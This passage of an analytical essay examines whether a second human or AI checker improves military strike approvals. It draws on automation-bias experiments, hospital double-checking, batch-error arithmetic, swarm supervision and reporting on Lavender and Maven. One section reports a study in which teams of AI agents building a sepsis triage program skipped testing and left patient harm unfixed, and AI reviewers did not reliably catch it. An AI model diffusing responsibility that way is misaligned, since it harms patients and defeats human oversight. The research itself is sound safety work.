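The remaining reason is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each critical booster joint had two rubber seals. Managers at the booster manufacturer first supported delaying the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts put more weight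 on pressure to launch or on NASA's habit of accepting known faults.

A commander might similarly allow riskier requests because two people will check them. If a second checker cuts the share of bad requests that get approved from 10% to 3.5%, the benefit would disappear if the number of bad requests rose to almost three times what it was.

Norman adds that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that two crews in Minuteman control centres deliberately left their blast door open while one officer slept. Air Force rules allow one officer to sleep only if the door is secure.

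### Replies to Sagan

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that these effects exist but pointed out that no public data showed how strong they were. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard was 75% effective, and each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would achieve nothing. Bunn instead lowered each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value for each added guard, so it never reached zero.

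Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps. One guard would fail 25% of the time. Two guards would each be 60% effective, but if they failed independently, both would fail 16% of the time. A third guard would bring no further gain. The model is therefore a better argument against using many checkers than against dual confirmation.

Bunn added that a larger staff makes a two-person rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Yellman also thought an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

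In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument with assumed numbers. Hiring more guards eventually reduced security when some of them might be working for the enemy and managers could not supervise them all. Neither carelessness nor riskier behaviour reduced security on its own, but carelessness wasted effort and increased the damage from infiltrators, and riskier behaviour left the system more vulnerable to them. Because the results depend on the assumptions, they can show how the effects might interact but not how large they are in real organisations.

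Bunn suggested using exercises to collect the missing data. An armed force could do this for strike approvals by planting 500 bad requests among valid ones, with no live weapons connected. If the two checkers in each pair made errors independently at the 10% rate, about 5 planted requests would get through. If 30% of their errors had a common cause, about 17 would. Downer warns that such tests can't prove the one-in-a-billion reliability that aviation regulators want, but these error rates are high enough to measure. The exercise might still understate the error rate, since people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

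## Whether a second person catches the machine's mistakes

The value of dual confirmation depends on how often the second checker repeats the first one's mistake. When both rely on a computer, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a likely cause of shared mistakes. Researchers have measured how people handle wrong advice in simulated flights and simulated drone strikes, and how well double-checking works on hospital wards.

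### One pilot or two

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* first measured how an automated aid affects a person working alone. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

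Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted the aid. Yet they handled about 89% of events correctly overall, compared with 84% for students without the aid. That supports the military case for automation, but the remaining mistakes were concentrated where the machine was wrong, and a second person would need to help there.

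Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a partner helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same screen while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both members that they were responsible for spotting problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

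Following 3.25 of six wrong instructions is an error rate of about 54%. If two people made such errors independently, both would accept a wrong instruction about 29% of the time (0.54²), or fewer than two times in six. With 48 crews of each kind, an improvement that large should have been obvious, though a reduction of half an error could easily have gone undetected. The second student therefore prevented far fewer errors than an independent checker would have.

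A co-pilot who was trained, or who had no arithmetic to do, might have contributed more. Skitka describes a parallel NASA experiment in which professional pilots flying in pairs still made these errors, but the experiment had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online make a decision before hearing from a machine. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

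When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those rounds, accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference, as a plain machine that answered in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

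The study used a memory test rather than a realistic surveillance task, and the researchers deliberately made it hard enough to leave people unsure. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. Changing one's mind when a machine disagrees can also be sensible. If a person is right 72% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the machine will be right in about 78% of their disagreements. But participants trusted the random robot about as much as a good one would deserve, and on average the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves.

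Participants formed their own judgment before they heard the robot's, but most then gave theirs up. For weapons, hiding the machine's answer until the operator has answered is therefore not enough if the operator can then change that answer. A stricter rule would require recording the operator's first answer and the machine's, and holding fire whenever they differ.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst, a comparison Holbrook and colleagues did not make with their robot. The respondents were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or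 as still in testing and training.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it should have contradicted about half of first answers. If almost nobody switched when the advice agreed with them, respondents switched in up to 46% of disagreements. They switched most often when the advice came from the well-trained human analyst. Among the less-tested advisers, they switched more often for the AI. A second officer may therefore also defer to a trusted colleague, which is a reason to hide a human's answer from that officer as well as a machine's.

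People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, in 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This compares different people and does not test a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that a little familiarity makes operators more careful. People who were better at the task also switched less, with those who got every practice round right changing their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

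Trained officers might defer to a machine less than students or members of the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work, which included all four that found no bias, found much weaker evidence of bias. Expertise does not protect completely, though, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were trained soldiers.

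### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, so researchers can count mistakes in real work. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records.

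Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out only 36 of these checks independently. For 3,296 doses they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The remaining 231 doses got an incomplete check or none.

Where the rules required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11% lower when it was done. The uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit. Since almost all the checks were primed, this is evidence against primed checking. Thirty-six cases are too few to show how well independent checking works.

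Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that the rules did not require them to check. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more thoughtfully when they have decided a check is worthwhile, but more careful nurses may also choose to check more often. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation of children's wards, helps explain the weak result. The researchers called primed checks "performative at best". Nurses did them because two people had to sign and there was too little time or staff for a more thorough check. One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found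 similar causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague.

The wider evidence on double-checking is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 relevant studies but rated only three as good quality, and only two of those measured the effect on errors. One observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found 56% lower odds of an error with double-checking.

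The other was a simulation in which researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. With a double check, only 33% caught a wrong dose, but that was more than the 9% who did with a single check. All of the double-check group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group. These results are encouraging for dual confirmation, but the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not a double check is required.

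Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agreeing that good studies were lacking but defending selective use of independent checks. The data fit both positions because hospitals have seldom carried out the independent checks their policies describe.

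Zhao and colleagues also recommend reserving double checks for higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to contradict this advice. The odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked only high-risk drugs as in units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, and it is hard to see why some checks would be worse than none. More likely, units that already had many errors introduced targeted checks, or units with targeted checks reported their errors more fully.

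### From the ward to the weapon

The hospital findings apply most directly to checks that compare two records. A nurse compares a label with a prescription, and headquarters staff can compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list, which they failed to do at Kunduz. But an operator deciding whether a blurred figure beside a truck is the enemy commander has no record that settles the question. An enemy may also try to deceive both checkers, which nurses rarely face.

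The time available also differs. A pair that takes 6.4 minutes per request could check about nine an hour. That may be enough for planned strikes, but a ship facing a missile that arrives in 83 seconds would not have time for even one check.

Hospitals can also find many of their mistakes by comparing records afterwards. But armed forces may never learn of theirs, particularly if, as Holbrook and colleagues note, they count the dead as combatants until someone proves otherwise. Officers could then approve bad requests for years without anyone correcting them.

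Officers who approve strikes probably face much the same pressure as nurses to turn a check into a formality. If every request needs two approvals and the queue is long, officers will be tempted to tell each other the answer, as nurses do. The force's records would then show two signatures for every strike, but not whether the second officer had looked at the evidence.

### An AI as the second checker

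Software could ease the shortage of people. It doesn't get bored, and it could compare a request with maps, flight plans and recorded data in seconds. But adding a second AI does not guarantee that either system will take responsibility for the result.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured how much safety the teams sacrificed compared with a single agent.

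With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two, so it did not consistently grow or shrink with capability. On another task, which was to keep misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

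Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix the harm they noticed. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

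Adding reviewers did not reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look specifically for safety problems. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and a manager reviewing everything.

A combination of two changes worked better. The manager wrote a safety document for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. These changes brought the sepsis teams back into the range of single agents, but in the news task one model still fell 8 points short.

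All the agents were Claude models, and none checked a target. The tasks tested how agents balanced conflicting goals, whereas a strike checker must often spot a factual mistake. Still, the results count against simply having one AI agent approve another's work. A reviewer that runs on the same model may miss the same mistakes, although the experiment did not test teams of different models.

The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment was also a second checker, and people abandoned correct answers when it disagreed with them. This suggests that AI should be allowed to object to a strike but not to supply one of the two approvals. If the AI objected, the system would pause the attack and show the evidence for the objection, such as coordinates that match a hospital.

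This arrangement also has drawbacks. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of valid requests, it would delay them, and an enemy might learn to trigger such false alarms. People may also check less carefully when the software flags nothing, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no alert. Officers would therefore still have to check the evidence themselves.

### Conditions for a useful second check

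The evidence favours five conditions. Experiments support some of them directly, while others are inferences from how people failed.

| Condition | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Each checker has separate data | Inferred |
| Neither sees the other's answer first | Inferred, mainly from the failure of primed checks |
| Both have time to look at the evidence | Partly tested, outside weapons |
| A named checker is responsible for the result | Tested with AI agents, with mixed evidence from pilots |
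| Checkers practise on planted errors | Tested for finding failures; inferred for preventing them |

Another of Skitka's experiments supports giving the second checker different evidence. Seventy students imagined an aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other. When the researchers told them how reliable each source was, the students mostly followed the more reliable one and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight simulations had overlooked their gauges rather than read and dismissed them. Showing the second checker conflicting evidence directly may therefore work better than a general instruction to be careful.

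More time probably helps, but only if checkers use it to examine something. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which combined less time with more obscured aircraft, switching rose by about 3 percentage points. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompting people to think analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. For life-or-death decisions, they suggest testing a compulsory period of thought before the advice appears.

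Naming a responsible person may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in flight scenarios and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The successful safety lead among the AI agents also had the power to fix problems anywhere in the system. A responsible officer should likewise have access to the underlying evidence and the authority to stop the strike.

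Training can make people less likely to follow a machine's wrong instructions. In the experiment with pairs, students who learned about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify". None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

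In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, only 55% of participants spotted an incorrect drug, and the median participant completed one of seven double-checking steps. A force that plants bad requests to measure error rates could therefore also identify pairs who sign without looking. To learn whether practice improves their checking, the force would need to test them again later with new errors and compare them with pairs who had not practised.

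## When one approval covers many people

Even a careful checker can fail if a single request covers too many people. The drone's request at the truck covers four people, but with other weapons, one approval could allow attacks on dozens. How much the approver can know about the targets depends on how the request describes them.

### Lists, groups, classes and swarms

| The request covers | Example | What the approver knows | What the approver doesn't know |
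|---|---|---|---|
| A list of named targets | Twelve enemy commanders | Who each person is and the evidence against each | Where each will be when the weapon fires, and who will be nearby |
| A specific group | One formation of ten tanks on a road | Where the group is and what surrounds it | Whether every vehicle belongs to the group |
| A class | Any tank of one type in a given area for six hours | The description, the area and the time limit | How many targets exist, where they are and who is near them |
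| A swarm attack | Thirty drones that divide the targets among themselves | The limits on the mission and the number of weapons | Which drone will attack which target, and in what order |

These labels are descriptive, and real requests often mix them. The request at the truck, for example, combines one listed man with three strangers.

A class approval works best when the class is distinctive and military. Tanks are a good example because few civilians drive them, though striking a tank parked beside a school may still endanger civilians. "Men carrying rifles" is a much worse class, because in many countries farmers and guards also carry rifles.

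In a swarm, the software may also change the plan during the attack. If one drone misses, another can take over its target, and if the first drone succeeds, the backup drone can move on to a target nobody expected it to reach. The number of people killed then depends partly on the software, unless the approval sets a maximum number of targets. A stop command must reach every drone.

Class and swarm approvals raise another problem even if the weapon never misidentifies anyone. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier might spare the crew of a broken-down tank, whereas a weapon with approval for the whole class would attack them. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to refrain central to human dignity, and object to autonomous weapons partly because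 such weapons would use force to the full extent the law allows. One answer is that the same freedom also lets soldiers act out of revenge, and that the spared crew may fight again later.

Approvers lose some freedom if they must accept or refuse a batch as a whole. An officer who is sure about nine targets and doubtful about the tenth will be tempted to approve all ten. Software can avoid this by letting the officer reject individual targets.

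### The arithmetic of a batch

If identification errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of targets

With a 10% error rate per person, the chance of at least one error is about 34% for four people, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. To have a 95% chance of making no errors among twenty people, the force would need an error rate of about 0.26%, or one in 390.

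Twenty separate approvals with the same error rate would produce two wrong identifications on average, just as one batch of twenty would. The danger of batching is that people may check each target less. An officer who spends two minutes on every request has only six seconds for each target in a batch of twenty.

Mistakes also cluster within a batch when they share a cause. If an out-of-date map marks a bus depot as a barracks, every bus there may become a target. A model that mistakes one make of lorry for a military vehicle will repeat the error with every lorry of that make on the road.

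Suppose one batch in ten relies on a faulty data file. In those batches 55% of identifications are wrong, and in the others 5% are, so the average error rate is still 10%. The table compares batches of twenty.

| Result in a batch of 20 | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| At least one error | 88% | 68% |
| At least five errors | 4% | 10% |
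| At least ten errors | About 1 in 140,000 | 7.5% |

When errors cluster, a batch is more likely to contain none, but batches with many errors are also far more common. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst batch will be. A second checker should examine each target and also look for anything the targets share, such as a single informant or database.

### How many systems one person can supervise

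The number of weapons under one operator also limits how well that operator can check each target. Engineers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = time a system can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention + 1

If each drone can search for nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten drones. The operator attends to the other nine while the first one searches.

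Fan-out falls sharply when the drones start requesting permission to fire. If each request needs five minutes of attention, fan-out is 9 ÷ 5 + 1, or 2.8, so an operator who can comfortably supervise ten searching drones could properly handle fewer than three. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the drones are alike, that they need attention one at a time and that the operator loses no time switching between them. But ten drones that find the same enemy column may all request permission at once.

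*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early simulations in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators in a search-and-rescue experiment thought they could manage 6.8 drones on average, or 7.5 with software that suggested what to do next. These figures are the operators' opinions, not measured limits.

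One person can supervise more machines by commanding them in groups instead of individually. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that a single human can. They studied field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at a US Army urban training site in 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building", and software chose which drones and ground robots would go. One signal from the commander could start a whole phase of the mission.

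Sensors on the commander's body helped to estimate workload. The algorithm produced an estimate every five seconds, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates crossed the threshold for overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. But this average doesn't show when the overload occurred, and overload matters much more when the commander is deciding whether to let the swarm attack.

The exercise also left out the hardest part of approving a strike, which is deciding whether a blurred figure is a fighter. Printed tags represented enemies and civilians, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. Although it is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, it provides very little evidence that a person can make 100 sound decisions about whom to kill.

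According to *GURU* (2026), DARPA reported in 2019 that each military drone needed at least one operator. But a DARPA programme had already let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, even when communications were offline.

Sudden growth in a swarm may also make it harder to supervise. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had little clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. An operator who suddenly inherits a colleague's drones might make similar mistakes. However, software could report a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues stress that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.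 They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the workable number depends on the task and the display.

A legal limit on drones per operator would therefore be hard to set. Commanders could instead limit how many requests to fire one person handles at a time. Drones with waiting requests would hold fire until an operator is free.

### Estimates of civilian harm and who may approve

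The closest established practice to extra confirmation for attacks on several people is the US method of estimating civilian harm, because a higher estimate can move the decision to a more senior commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis:

1. An initial analysis looks for civilian or protected sites near the target.
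2. A general analysis considers the effects of precision-guided weapons.
3. A weaponeering analysis considers particular weapons and fuzes.
4. A refined analysis adds detail, such as how far buildings would shield people from the blast.
5. A casualty analysis estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure, partly from tables of population density.

Analysts generally go to the next level only if the weapon's effects might still reach a civilian site. A tank in an empty desert may need only the first level of analysis, while a target in an apartment block may need all five. Commanders then use the estimate to judge proportionality and refer some cases to a separate review for sensitive targets.

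In the war against Islamic State, commanders used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If analysts expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number, the commander needed a superior's permission. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said the value was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

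This procedure took time, and Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that targets could escape while officers waited for approval from above. It also reports that in late 2015 the Pentagon moved more of these decisions from Central Command to the general running the war. The change made approvals faster by removing a layer of review from some of the riskiest strikes. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon dropped the numerical values from its doctrine in 2018.

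The US method still offers a model for a second confirmation, because it reserves senior officers' time for the strikes that seem most dangerous to civilians. But it has two weaknesses when a force attacks many targets.

A limit on each strike does not limit the total. If the limit is five civilian deaths, a commander could approve ten strikes that would each kill three, or 30 in all, without asking anyone. The estimate of civilian deaths also assumes that the target has been correctly identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that positive identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. If 10% of identifications are wrong, ten strikes on individuals will kill one wrongly identified person on average, even if the estimate is zero for every strike.

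### Lavender

The best-known account of approvals on a very large scale is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation of Israel's targeting in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli military denies much of it.

According to these officers, Lavender was a program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people as suspects, most of them junior.

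About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and concluded that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers use the lists without examining the evidence for each person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to everyone Lavender marked, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. But the true number is unknown. Officers lowered the score needed for an attack when they were short of targets, which would probably have raised the error rate. The army also did not attack everyone on the list.

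The reported check could catch few of the mistakes. It would reveal an error if the software had marked a woman, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings, but it would miss a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. The senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that most of the errors came from phones passed to a son, a brother or a stranger.

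Some errors would also have clustered. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Software trained this way would tend to mark other people who communicated like civil defence workers.

Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the number later fell to five and then rose again. The army reportedly approved more than 100 civilian deaths for strikes on some senior commanders. These figures far exceed the American ones that Gersten described. If this account is right, the army set limits for whole ranks of militants, so officers did not weigh each target's value against the expected harm, even though Lavender listed targets by name.

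Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that checking every junior militant was a poor use of scarce staff, and that in war an army has to accept some errors. B. trusted statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software might make fewer mistakes than grieving or angry soldiers, but the army could have used it to narrow the list and still required an analyst to examine the evidence for each person.

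Israel's military, the IDF, told The Guardian that the tool was "not a system, but simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It also said that analysts must check every target independently, that commanders assess expected civilian harm for each strike, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

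The accounts may conflict partly because the IDF cited its directives while the officers described what they did. But their descriptions of the software cannot both be correct. The claim about 37,000 suspects rests on four witnesses, the casualty allowances on two and the 20-second checks on one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports the concern about shared data, but not any particular figure in the +972 account.

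### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

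A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. The review of each target could have taken longer, because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared much of the list long before the war. The public figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target or how often officers rejected one.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's account. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. Reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but these explanations remain allegations. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its findings by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military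 had delayed a related intelligence review.

Public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what the people who approved the strike saw. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this was an outsider's opinion. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a second officer would have needed a newer source, such as a recent image of the site, to catch the mistake.

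Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material for each target, which makes mistakes inevitable. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Faster analysis could give people more time to check each target, but only if commanders don't use all of it to attack more targets.

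Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the choice between a human and a machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often resulted from assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures could repeat such errors faster.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. This counts against claims that AI had already made targeting safer. But it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them could have changed in the same period.

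### When to require a second confirmation

A force could require a second confirmation only when a request becomes riskier. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | A request covers more than three people | Crews can split the request |
| New target set | The drone may now attack lorries as well as tanks | Commanders can define the set broadly from the start |
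| Wider area | The search extends into the next town | A small area may hold more civilians than a large one |
| Higher casualty estimate | Expected civilian deaths rise from zero to two | The estimate leaves out unseen people and wrongly identified targets |

The HALO Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a review before a force widens a weapon's target set. This is useful because old evidence may not apply to the new targets. The requirement would also apply to the request at the truck, whereas one based on a casualty estimate might not if the software labelled all four people as fighters.

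The number of people is the easiest trigger to apply, but it measures risk crudely. A column of ten tanks may hold 30 soldiers and no civilians, while a single man targeted in a market may be misidentified and have a hundred people around him. Forces could therefore exempt military vehicles that two independent sensors have identified, and use the casualty estimate as the trigger for targets near civilians.

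The main objection is delay. Suppose targets stay in view for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. If the second check takes one minute per person, checking four people would take four minutes, and about a third of the targets would leave before it ended. Checking twenty people would take 20 minutes, and about 86% would leave. An enemy who escapes may later kill soldiers or civilians. Several checkers could divide a large batch, but a force in battle may not have them to spare.

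Crews under pressure may also split their requests. If the rule applies above three people, a crew can divide twelve people into four requests of three. At a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one of the twelve is the wrong person is still 72%. Splitting does some good if it makes the approver examine each small group properly, but it defeats the rule if the approver clicks "yes" to all four without examining them.

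A running total would make it harder to get around the limit by splitting requests. The clearance server could add up the people covered by related requests in the past hour and require a second confirmation when the total passed the limit. During heavy fighting, though, almost every request might need a second confirmation, and approvals would be delayed while they waited for the second checkers. Exempting missile defence would at least keep the most urgent requests from being delayed this way.

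No well-known public trial has tested such a rule. The swarm studies measured workload and monitoring, not whether a second person would catch a wrong target in a batch. An exercise could test this by planting scattered and clustered errors in batches of 4, 10 and 20 targets. It should also record how many valid targets escape during the second check and whether crews start splitting their requests.

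## False alarms and automated escalation between states

A mistaken strike can start a chain of counterattacks if the target belongs to another state. If both states let software launch counterattacks, several may occur before either government knows about the first.

### Two forces that answer each other

In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. Each navy has programmed its boats to return fire and its missile batteries to strike the source of any attack. One boat's software mistakes a collision for an attack and fires, and both sides' systems then respond to each other as programmed. If each response takes two seconds, the conflict could escalate ten times in 20 seconds, before a minister could telephone an order to stop.

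CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the danger of automated escalation between states. CNAS, another American think tank, warned in 2021 that people could lose control of escalation. It also noted that some Chinese scholars call the point where combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity".

Something similar happened on the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices down by about 9% before they recovered. During the fall, a futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to steady. No one could impose a similar pause on two navies, because they have no equivalent of an exchange that can stop all its traders at once.

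Each navy could instead require a person to approve every step up. If those people refused 20% of the time, the chance of reaching the tenth step would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. Each pause would also give someone time to discover the collision. But the calculation assumes refusals are independent, and officers who have just lost a ship may refuse less often.

The opposing view is that the pause could lose the war. If a force under fire loses 10% of its remaining launchers every minute, a ten-minute pause leaves it with about 35%. Both navies might be safer if both paused, but each has a reason to stop pausing if it expects the other to fire first. A partial solution is to let defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require approval before anyone fires at the ships or bases that launched them. The missiles carry no people, so intercepting them is less likely to provoke a reply.

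### RAND's game with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation, tested these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded future Chinese, American and allied forces with many autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the players' moves.

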